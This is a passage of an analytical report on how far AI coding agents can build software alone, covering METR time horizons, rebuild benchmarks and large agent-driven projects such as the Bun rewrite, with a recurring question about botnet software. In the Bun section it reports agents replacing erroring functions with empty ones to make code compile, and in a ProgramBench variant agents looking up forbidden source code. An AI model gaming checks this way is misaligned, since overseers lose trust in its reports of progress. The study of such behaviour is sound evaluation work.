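A likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for an agent. Suppose an agent always completes half of all tasks, regardless of length, while its chance of completing any of the other half halves with every 1.6 hours of task length. At 12 hours, it almost never completes tasks from the other half, so its overall success rate is about 50%. Its overall rate is 80% when it completes 60% of the other half, which happens at about 1 hour 11 minutes. This hypothetical agent has nearly the same two horizons as Opus 4.6, but no single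 failure rate describes it. GPT-5's results fit the same pattern, since it always solved a third of the tasks of similar length and never solved another third.

Some of the gap comes from the measurement itself. In METR's test with no failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to a little over two hours, much closer to the 2.9 hours that the half-life model would predict from the 50% horizon of nine hours. Noise in the human times also adds to the gap. After a rough correction for it, METR's standard curve gives 7 hours 38 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 16 minutes at 80%, while the half-life model would predict about 2 hours 27 minutes at 80%. The gap shrinks in both cases but doesn't disappear.

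The choice of formula matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to AI results on a collection of mathematical puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave similar horizons. According to the study, the logistic curve is a convenient summary of the data and doesn't explain how a model fails.

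Because results vary between tasks, a person's estimate of how long a job will take is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it alone. Husain and colleagues similarly couldn't tell beforehand which tasks Devin would complete successfully.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that Mythos Preview exhausted the test only at that level. He is right on the second point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. But a few failures on trivial tasks can halve the 80% figure. The 80% horizon also rose from about one hour to four within a few months, which suggests that reliability is improving quickly, and METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown similarly over the longer run.

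### Tidy tasks and real work

The tasks themselves are a more serious limitation. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. The conditions that are missing or rare in these tasks come up occasionally for a website's owner but constantly for a botnet's operator, because other people are trying to shut the botnet down and one careless step can expose it. Witkin's conclusion that the graph shows almost nothing of substance goes too far, since building software to a clear specification is useful work and agents have plainly become better at it. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by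 an automatic check.

Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the difference could be. According to Naam, AI models at Google succeed 80% of the time at tasks that would take an employee about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Based on the models' scores on other tests, he estimates that their 80% horizons on METR's scale would be 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

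Part of this gap comes from measuring different people's time. An employee who knows the code might need a tenth of the time a newcomer does, so nine minutes at Google could correspond to 90 on METR's scale. That would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam's comparison also uses a projected horizon, which METR hasn't measured, and employees may give an AI different work than a test designer would. The exact ratio is therefore doubtful, but the direction agrees with METR's own findings.

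METR has begun to include such work. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the tasks now include much longer ones than before and some that call for judgment. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for this task, compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

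Another of METR's new measures uses money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper option only below that budget. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two made the training 1% and 1.5% faster. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each 1% would cost about $2,500 in human work. Agents can't reach a maximum score on this measure, as they can on a set of tests, because there is always more speed to gain. But the result depends heavily on the starting point, because a heavily optimised program is hard for anyone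 to improve further.

### A forecast for the end of 2026

At the beginning of 2026, Opus 4.5 led METR's ranking with a 50% horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, gave a median forecast at the time of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up.

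Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours within weeks. By May, METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which was already above the bottom of her range with more than seven months left.

It is uncertain how far the horizon had risen by December. From five hours in late November 2025, it would reach about 20 hours at the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, about 40 if it doubled every 131 days, and more than 110 if it doubled every 89 days. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimates 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. That would fall between Cotra's median and the top of her range, and close to the 131-day trend. But Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, so his estimate assumes that the past relationship between such scores and METR's horizon still holds for tasks longer than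 any in the original set.

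## Can an agent build a whole program from nothing?

METR's longest tasks take a person about 30 hours, but building a whole program often takes weeks. In several newer tests, an agent has to build one from an empty folder and make most of the design decisions itself. These tests are therefore direct evidence on the first premise of the argument from coding agents to botnets, that agents can build complete software without human help.

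Claude Opus 4.7 fully rebuilt none of the 200 programs in one test but had a 56% success rate in another that works in almost the same way. The rules of the tests explain much of the difference. They also suggest that the best agents can now build many small and medium-sized programs alone if they get a precise description of what the program should do.

### The rules

In *MirrorCode*, as in *ProgramBench*, an agent has to rebuild programs that it can run but not read. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools and compression software. The research group Epoch AI developed the test with METR, which also funded the work (Rein, 2026). A third test, *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), starts from a written description instead of a running program. The agent has to deliver a finished project that works without further installation or repair.

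| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode | Zero2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 200 | 25 | 17 |
| What the agent gets | The running program and its documentation | The running program, its documentation and sample tests | A product description and an exact list of the functions to provide |
| What is hidden | The source code and all tests | The source code and about a third of the tests | The source code and all tests |
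| What counts as success | Every test passes | Every test passes | Every test passes |
| Limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | In the original study, 1 billion tokens for most programs and no time limit | 2 hours |

All three keep the agent away from the original code. ProgramBench and MirrorCode block internet access. Zero2Repo allows it but blocks code-hosting sites and installation of the original project.

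Two other tests start from text. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asks for 104 Python libraries and gives the agent one document for each, about 18,800 tokens long on average. The score is the average share of the original project's tests that the new library passes, with no pass mark for individual tasks. The best agents reached only about 40% in December 2025. By November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Lyu and colleagues reported a score about 11 points higher for GPT-5.6 Sol on a sample of the tasks, so a single score for a model can easily be off by ten points.

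*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write 22 systems from official standards, such as those for ZIP files and web pages. The agent sees 10% of the tests and can submit repeatedly, learning each time only whether it passed or failed. In February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 19 of the 22 systems, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Both completed all six easy systems and failed mostly on the harder ones.

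### One task from start to finish

The first task in Zero2Repo, Tomlparse, comes from an existing Python library called tomli. TOML is a text format for settings files, and a TOML parser turns such a file into data that a program can use. Yang, Shi and colleagues changed the name and removed other clues to make the original library harder to recognise.

The agent starts in an empty folder with Python installed. It gets the two documents and an instruction to build everything, test its own work and write a specific one-line file when it is finished. If it ends the session without writing that file, the attempt fails, however good the code is.

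One requirement is that the library must let its user supply a converter that keeps the exact value of numbers with a decimal point. Python normally stores 0.1 as a very close approximation, which can lead to small rounding errors. If a settings file contains a 1 and a 1.0, only the 1.0 may go through the converter. If the converter returns a list, the library must report a different error from the one for an invalid file. A programmer could easily overlook this last rule, and few users would notice the mistake.

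After the agent submits, a test program copies the folder to a fresh container with no network and runs 302 hidden tests. One of them checks that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1. The test program doesn't install or build anything, so the agent has to leave the project ready to use.

Yang, Shi and colleagues also had to check that the tests worked. The original library, adapted to the new names, had to pass all of them, while versions with deliberate faults and an empty folder had to fail. These checks caught several mistakes, including a set of tests that accepted a program that broke one of the stated rules.

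Of the 18 combinations of model and harness, 14 passed all 302 tests. Two others passed 301 and scored zero.

### Near misses

The best combination, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, solved 15 of the 17 tasks, averaging 15 minutes and less than $5 per task. Its two failures were a library for another settings format, where it passed 505 of 507 tests, and a navigation program that no combination solved, where it passed 308 of 320.

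Most runs that failed the hidden tests came close to passing. Of the 306 runs, 134 succeeded and 121 failed at least one hidden test. Of those 121, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, including 23 that passed at least 99%.

The remaining 51 runs never produced a complete result. The agent ran out of time in 28 of them and ended the session without submitting in 19. For anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, failing to finish is worse than a small mistake in a finished program. But none of the 51 runs used a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the strongest models seem to have mostly overcome this problem, at least on tasks of this size.

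Near misses are common because a program must pass every test to count, so small chances of error add up, as they do over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each tested behaviour right, independently of the others. It has a 74% chance of passing all 302 tests for Tomlparse, but only a 46% chance of passing 770 tests, the median number in *ProgramBench*. At 99% per behaviour, the chances fall to 5% and 0.04%. These figures exaggerate the effect because real tests are not independent, and one fault can break many at once. But two agents of similar quality can still end up with very different scores.

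The number of tasks that the same model solved varied widely between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 in Codex but only 12 in OpenCode, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code, its own developer's harness. However, GPT-6 Astra passed at least 98.4% of the tests on each of the five tasks it failed in OpenCode, and it solved one task there that it had failed in Codex. Some of the difference is probably luck, because each model and harness combination had only one run per task.

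Whether a near miss should count as a failure depends on what the program is for. Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule in *ProgramBench* because a single failed test can point to a basic flaw, and because the share of tests passed doesn't measure how much of the program works. That is a good reason not to treat a program that passes 95% of its tests as nearly done. However, many people would happily use a tool that mishandles one rare option. Most software buyers don't require an exact copy, and a criminal who needs a program to work on most infected devices probably wouldn't either.

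A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a copy matches the original. In a sample of 100 *ProgramBench* projects, the tests ran 79.7% of the original program's lines on average, so part of the code stayed unchecked. For FFmpeg, a large program for converting video, they ran less than half of the lines. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass while running many times slower than the original.

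### Why one model scored both 0% and 56%

Yang and colleagues ran nine models on *ProgramBench* in May 2026, and none passed every test for any of the 200 programs. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, and the models did best on small command-line tools. Still, half of the programs have fewer than about 8,600 lines, so size can't be the main reason that no model fully passed any of them.

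In MirrorCode, the same model rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251, according to the test's project page, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. On *ProgramBench*, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per task.

Agents on *ProgramBench* submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of all runs, and nearly all the others were runs of two Claude models that used up the six hours. GPT-5.4 stopped early even though the limits did not force it to, making an average of only 16 model calls per task. It typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. These results show what the agents did when nobody pushed them to continue, so they are a poor test of what an agent can do on work that would take a person weeks.

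MirrorCode lets agents run the visible tests at any time and see which ones fail, which gives them a reason to continue. On *ProgramBench*, an agent can compare its program with the original, but it has to think of the comparisons itself, and Lyu and colleagues found that agents tended to stop as soon as they passed one of their own narrow checks. The visible tests probably explain much of the gap between the two results, but we can't tell exactly how much because the two benchmarks also use different programs.

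The benchmarks also differ in how well they specify the program. An agent that could read the source code wrote the tests for *ProgramBench*, but the agent being tested has to work out the same behaviour without seeing the code. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that uses a command or option missing from the documentation. Some programmers who read the published tasks disagree, pointing to two undocumented commands in the tests for seqtk, the tool for biological sequences. Even documented features can be hard to reproduce. An agent can run FFmpeg as often as it likes, but anyone would struggle to work out a complete video format from examples alone. In MirrorCode, sample tests show the agent which parts of a program matter, and Epoch AI selected far fewer programs.

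The results from May are also out of date. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol passed about four fifths of the hidden tests, again without visible tests, so newer models are better at finding out what a program does and at continuing until they have built it.

Code can pass tests without being well written. Yang and colleagues compared the agents' solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests with the original programs. The agents' versions had a median of 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Part of the difference is due to features that the agents left out. The rest is due to their tendency to put everything in a few large files, with fewer and longer functions, which may make the code harder to change later.

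### What a long build costs

Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or five to 42 times the 16 hours beyond which METR considers its own measurements unreliable. The two figures are not on the same scale, so they do not show that Opus 4.7 has a time horizon of several weeks. The gotree estimate is very wide because it is a judgment, not a timed attempt. MirrorCode also gives the agent an exact specification and hundreds or thousands of automatic checks, which suits agents better than most long jobs do.

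Gotree doesn't count as solved under the strict rule because even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests. The failed test concerns a rarely used command for changing dates. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems more reasonable than calling it a failure, since these versions do practically everything the toolkit does.

An agent worked on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. The run shows that a harness with compaction can keep an agent working for weeks, but it is little evidence of the agent's ability. Epoch AI doesn't present the run as a success, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any program in the largest category.

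That report seems to conflict with Epoch AI's own account, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 466*. In that account, Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Perhaps Epoch AI counts near-perfect copies as "rebuilt", as it does for gotree, while The Decoder counts only perfect ones. If so, an agent came very close to copying a program almost four times the size of gotree.

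Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run above 99%. Agents did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and they also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that verifies where emails come from. The Decoder reports success rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Opus 4.7's rate is lower than 17 out of 25, or 68%, because a program counts among the 17 if any model copied it perfectly once. The 56% figure is the better guide for someone who has to rely on a single attempt, and the 68% figure for someone who can make several and tell which one worked.

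Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard for newer models, but its scores can't be compared with these. It leaves out the small programs and uses only the 15 medium and large ones, each in two programming languages. An attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens, ten times the earlier limit for most programs, but must end within seven days, which would have ruled out the 19-day run.

The choice of programs alone can change a score a lot. If every program counts equally, a model that always rebuilds the ten small programs and four of the other 15 scores 14 out of 25, or 56%, on the full set, but 4 out of 15, or 27%, on the leaderboard's set. The leaderboard's larger token budget raises scores, since it gives agents more chances on the medium-sized programs. Even so, a newer model could score lower on the leaderboard than Opus 4.7 did in the original study and still be better.

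Costs don't follow a simple trend either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 costs a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 costs three times as much as GPT-5. In Zero2Repo, spending more did not reliably lead to more solved tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven of the 17 tasks for a total of $3.36. Qwen3.8 Max worked for more than 29 hours, longer than any other model, and solved six.

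In tokens, a small program costs between a few cents and a few dollars, and one the size of gotree costs a few hundred dollars. Hiring an engineer to write gotree would mean paying for 80 hours of work, even at the low estimate of two weeks. The price of tokens is unlikely to stop someone who wants an agent to write software, including software for a botnet.

### Building or remembering

All three main tests use open-source projects, and the models have probably seen much of the code in training. An agent that reproduces a program from memory has not shown that it can build a new one. Several of the tests include a check for this.

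Yang and colleagues repeated *ProgramBench* but required agents to use a different programming language from the original. If agents were mainly copying memorized code, their scores should have dropped. Scores did drop for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the other models scored about the same as before. This is evidence against word-for-word copying as the main explanation. Memory could still have helped, because a model can use what it memorized about how a program works to write it in another language.

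In another variant, agents had internet access and were explicitly told not to cheat. Reviewing models flagged cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. The reviewers often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. The lookups suggest that these agents had not memorized the code, since they would then have had little reason to look it up. But they also mean that an agent's success with open internet access is weak evidence that it can build something new.

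Epoch AI screened the programs in MirrorCode for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation was not the main reason for the results, though it may have contributed, and expects similar performance on unfamiliar code. This conclusion is sensible, but the screen detects only what a model reproduces when prompted, and the model may have learned more about a program than that.

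Zero2Repo allows a rough comparison between familiar projects and others. Yang, Shi and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that models have very likely seen. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, agents solved 51% of these and 31% of the six tasks added later. Familiarity may explain the gap, but the later tasks also use different languages and may be harder. The leading combination solved nearly the same share of both groups, with ten of the 11 well-known projects and five of the six others.

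How well known a program is also poorly predicted whether the agents could rebuild it. Only two of the 18 combinations rebuilt Click, a widely used library for making command-line programs, while 13 rebuilt zroar, a data-storage library in the much less common language Zig. If the agents were relying mostly on memory, we would expect more of the combinations to rebuild Click than zroar.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from SWE-AGI, which Zhang and colleagues designed with this problem in mind. Agents have to write in MoonBit, a new language with little public code, and most of the systems they have to build didn't exist in it yet. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore could not have copied its 19 working systems from existing MoonBit projects. It could still draw on similar programs in other languages and on the standards, which are public. The agents also got a fixed interface, which settled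 some of the design.

Together, these checks make it unlikely that agents merely reproduce memorized code. Prior knowledge surely helps them, as it helps a programmer who has read many parsers and then writes one. This still makes it harder to measure how well an agent would cope with something truly new. It matters less for most practical purposes, because much of the software that people want, including the programs that run a botnet, resembles software that already exists.

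### The description does part of the work

An agent that starts with an empty folder may still have detailed information about what to build. To prepare each NL2Repo task, annotators worked through an existing library and described every function that the tests would use, and a Python expert reviewed the result. The description for Tomlparse, for example, specifies which error to report when a converter returns a list. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program to see immediately what it does in any situation.

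Someone with an idea for a program usually has nothing like this. They may not know how the program should handle unusual cases until people have used it for a while. Without the tests, an experienced developer would have to make many of the decisions that the tests settle in advance. If the agent makes these decisions alone, there are no hidden tests to show whether they were right. High scores on these tests therefore support the first premise only for programs that someone can describe exactly or let the agent copy.

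Clark concludes from MirrorCode that an agent that can learn how an unfamiliar program works just by using it might also learn to reproduce other things by interacting with them. This ability is real and useful, since developers often have to work with systems that lack good documentation. But the programs in these tests are easy to learn from. They are on the same machine as the agent, which can repeat an experiment thousands of times without anyone objecting. Yang and colleagues also removed tests on which the original program gave inconsistent results. Live websites and other people's devices are rarely that predictable.

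## Can agents deliver websites and products fit for real use?

By mid-2026, coding agents could build much of a website without help, but even the best ones left faults that no business could accept. A website fit for real use needs buttons that work, and it must handle situations its builder never tried, such as two customers ordering the last item at the same moment or someone entering a date that doesn't exist. Agents have written software that is now in wide use, but in those projects an experienced engineer supervised them and a working program already existed.

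### Copies of well-known online services

In *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (2026), Chauhan, Varia and colleagues had eight models build copies of business services such as the appointment calendar Calendly, the shop system Shopify and the design tool Figma. The researchers work for Mercor, which sells training data and tests to AI developers. Each model attempted each of twelve tasks three times, always in the same harness. Each attempt started from an empty folder and a specification that described in detail how other programs would communicate with the service but left the architecture open.

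Two sets of hidden tests then graded the result. Between 39 and 187 automatic checks sent requests directly to the service, and a separate AI agent tried to complete typical tasks in a browser by clicking and typing. Experts had written a reference version of each product, which had to score 100% in three grading runs before Mercor accepted the task. This makes it unlikely that errors by the browser agent caused most of the failures. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), another test of whole web applications, also relies on a browser agent.

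GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score with 74%, followed by GPT-5.5 (73%), Grok 4.5 (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (65%). The other four models scored between 27% and 42%. Results also depended heavily on the type of feature:

| Type of feature | Example | Tests passed, all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Logging in | 79% |
| Validation | Rejecting a malformed date | 63% |
| Basic data operations | Creating, changing and deleting a customer record | 53% |
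| Concurrency | Handling two orders for the last item | 50% |
| Time logic | Converting between time zones | 43% |
| User experience | Completing a task in the browser | 32% |

The weaker models pull these averages down a lot. GPT-5.5 failed 19% of the combined checks for concurrency, time logic and invalid requests, while GLM-5.2 failed 73%. One of the best models would therefore have built a much better product than the table suggests.

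It would still have had serious faults. In 22 of the 24 copies of Shopify, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last unit. The four best models built 12 of the 24, so at least ten of their copies had this fault. Sixteen of the 24 copies of Calendly let two people book the same appointment, and 18 offered appointments in the hour that the clocks skip when daylight saving time begins. Programmers have standard solutions for these problems, but an agent won't see the problems if it tests its site as a single user on an ordinary day.

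Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models reliably build standard features but struggle with the one difficult capability at the core of each product. For example, copies of Calendly passed 84% of the tests of basic features but only 33% of the scheduling tests. The conclusion is probably broadly right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The pass rate for basic data operations was only 53%, so the models hardly built those reliably. For each product, the researchers also compare the group of tests the models did best on with the group they did worst on, which would produce a gap even if the core features were no harder than the rest.

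The two sets of tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same product. GPT-5.5's copies of HubSpot, a customer database for sales teams, passed about 85% of the direct checks but only about 14% of the browser tests, because users couldn't reach many of the functions. GPT-5.6 Sol's sites tended to seem to work in the browser, but the direct checks showed that the service had stored the wrong data or none at all. An owner who can't program would notice a missing button immediately, but might not learn about missing data until a customer complained.

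### When the request is vague

Few people who want a website could write a specification like Mercor's. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use requests closer to ordinary ones in *ICAE-Bench*, an academic test with 480 projects in twelve programming languages. They took existing open-source projects, wrote a full specification for each, and cut it from about 6,800 tokens to a request of about 280. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. That user answers only from a prepared list of requirements, so it can't invent new ones or give away the solution.

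The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. Out of 480 projects, each of the six models delivered between 1 and 13 that passed every test.

Missing information explains only part of this. On a set of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues gave the models all the answers in advance, and four of the six still did worse than with the complete specification. When GLM-5.1 was allowed 24 questions instead of 16, the share of hidden requirements it uncovered rose from 64% to 71%, but it passed slightly fewer tests. Agents apparently have trouble keeping track of scattered answers and combining them into one consistent design.

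Peng and colleagues got a far larger improvement by putting example files with inputs and expected outputs in GLM-5.1's folder, ready to run. Its score on the smaller projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The model could have got the same examples by asking, so the benefit came mainly from being able to run them at once and see what failed. Some of the gain may have come from the files showing the exact format in which the hidden tests would call the program, but scores also rose on tests that the examples didn't include.

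The harness had a similarly large effect. On the smaller projects, GPT-5.5 passed 53.3% of the tests in Claude Code but only 31.5% in OpenHands. Mercor used a single harness, so its scores may understate what some models can do.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an older academic test, gave agents 20 programming projects from university courses. The overall acceptance rate was 27.38%, but the models date from 2025 and such figures age quickly. Even then, Codex with GPT-5 earned about 77 of 100 points for working code, because a project could fail a few tests and still get most of the points. Wrong answers accounted for 42% of the failures, and programs that ran too slowly accounted for 14%.

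### Four large projects

Outside benchmarks, companies have used agents for much larger programs. Four projects from 2026 attracted particular attention:

| Project | What the agents started from | Time | Cost of tokens | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, a program that runs JavaScript | 535,496 lines of working code and a large test suite | 11 days | $165,000 | About 780,000 lines |
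| GitHub's Copilot runtime | A working program | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Over 800,000 lines |
| Anthropic's C compiler | An empty project, existing test collections and another compiler to compare with | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | About 100,000 lines |
| Cursor's web browser | An empty project and some open-source components | A few weeks | Practically unlimited budget | Over a million lines |

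*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, software with more than 22 million downloads a month, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been a persistent problem in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

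He spent about three hours with the model working out how typical pieces of Zig code should look in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. Then he tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, up to 64 agents worked at once. For each change, one agent wrote the code and two others reviewed it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. A fourth agent made the corrections.

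Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first large run, agents were undoing one another's unsaved work. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Without someone watching, an agent could have kept making mistakes like these for a long time while reporting steady progress.

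Between these interventions, the agents did a great deal without him. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors. According to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents worked on them from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, while Sumner and his team slept for part of that time. Two days after the first full test run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work.

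The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, and his team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent had left a placeholder in the code that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June 17, and Willison (2026), an independent developer, found the unreleased version's number in his copy of Claude Code.

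In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), questions whether a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code was good enough to approve a million lines that nobody had reviewed. He has an interest in defending Zig, but the 19 faults show that he is right about the tests. However, a translation only has to be as good as the program it replaces, and Rust's compiler adds a check that the old code never had. Sumner also compared much of the new code with the old himself, although no one could have read all of it carefully in 11 days.

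GitHub's project was similar in size but much slower. The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, so agents rebuilt the software that agents run in. Toub (2026), who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. GitHub's advertising credited one engineer and a team of agents. According to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, that is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. Even with that review, no person read all of the new code.

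GitHub replaced its Copilot runtime step by step, rather than all at once as Sumner did. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 separate sets of changes, with automatic tests and human review, while the company continued to release new versions. The project took nine times as long as Bun's but cost less in tokens, so the extra time probably went into review and keeping the product usable rather than into slower work by the agents. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new runtime was at least three times as fast as the old one.

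The other two projects had no old version to translate. In February 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, which turns programs in the language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he designed the harness and kept improving the tests. When all the agents got stuck on the same error while compiling the operating system Linux, he had the established compiler GCC handle most of the files so that each agent could look for errors in different files.

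The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed about 99% of a demanding test suite. It still needed GCC for a few steps, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with its optimisations switched off. One of the first outside users reported that it failed on "Hello world", the standard beginner's program, because it couldn't find the system's header files. The fault is easy to fix, but it shows that a program can pass thousands of difficult tests and still fail when someone new first uses it.

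Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents build a web browser. Its chief operating officer said they had produced 1.3 million lines of code in six days. Buntz (2026) reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that the engineer Wilson Lin ran the project over a few weeks, with hundreds or thousands of agents at a time. The browser could display Wikipedia and, with some black boxes in place of images, CNN. The code draws on Mozilla's browser engine Servo and a ready-made page layout library, so the company's description of the browser as built "from scratch" is only partly accurate.

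Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, read the code and called it "a tangle of spaghetti". He thought the design could never support a real browser engine. He isn't against using AI for this, but thinks people need to be involved at every level. His criticism is more serious than a list of bugs because agents can fix bugs one at a time, but fixing a bad design may require starting again.

### What an existing program provides

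Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, explains that translating a program is much safer than writing it anew because a translation keeps years of fixes for unusual cases that customers ran into. Developers who start over have to rediscover those cases. His company had an AI model move its command-line tool from Python to Rust, one command at a time, in more than 40 reviewed steps. Danjou cannot write Rust, but he knew what the tool was supposed to do.

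Bun's agents had an old program to consult and tests to run, as agents do in *MirrorCode*. The C compiler had no predecessor, but its agents had a published language standard, existing tests and a second compiler for comparison. Browsers also have standards, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a page looks right and whether the design will hold up. The agents that copied online services had a specification but no visible tests, and they missed the kinds of cases that a company learns about from its customers.

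Four projects can't prove that the tests caused the difference in results, partly because Bun's agents used a much newer model than the compiler and browser projects, which date from early 2026. The GLM-5.1 experiment is better evidence because only the example files changed.

Gergely names three conditions for repeating what Sumner did: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. The first condition matters most for whether agents can build software by themselves. None of these four projects was built by agents alone, even in the looser sense that only rules out skilled work after the first instruction. Sumner and Carlini each made decisions during the work that a beginner could not have made. The tests of web products do meet this looser definition, and agents did considerably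 worse in them.

### Work that a client would accept

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests whether agents can deliver work that a customer would pay for. It gives them real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

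In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but a favourable choice of settings is unlikely to explain a rise this large, and the two models at 21% also scored about eight times the original result.

The index includes projects in animation, architectural drawing and audio production, where an agent may fail because it can't judge how something looks or sounds. An agent could therefore be better at building websites than its overall score suggests. The index also assesses work only at delivery, so it doesn't show whether a product would still work after a year of updates and complaints.

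As with the rebuilt programs in *MirrorCode*, a 41% success rate is more useful to a buyer who can recognise a bad result and try again than to one who has to rely on the first attempt.

### How secure the code is

A product that satisfies its client can still be easy to break into. In 18 of the 24 copies of Figma in Mercor's test, one user could open another user's private workspace, a flaw that someone using only their own account would never notice.

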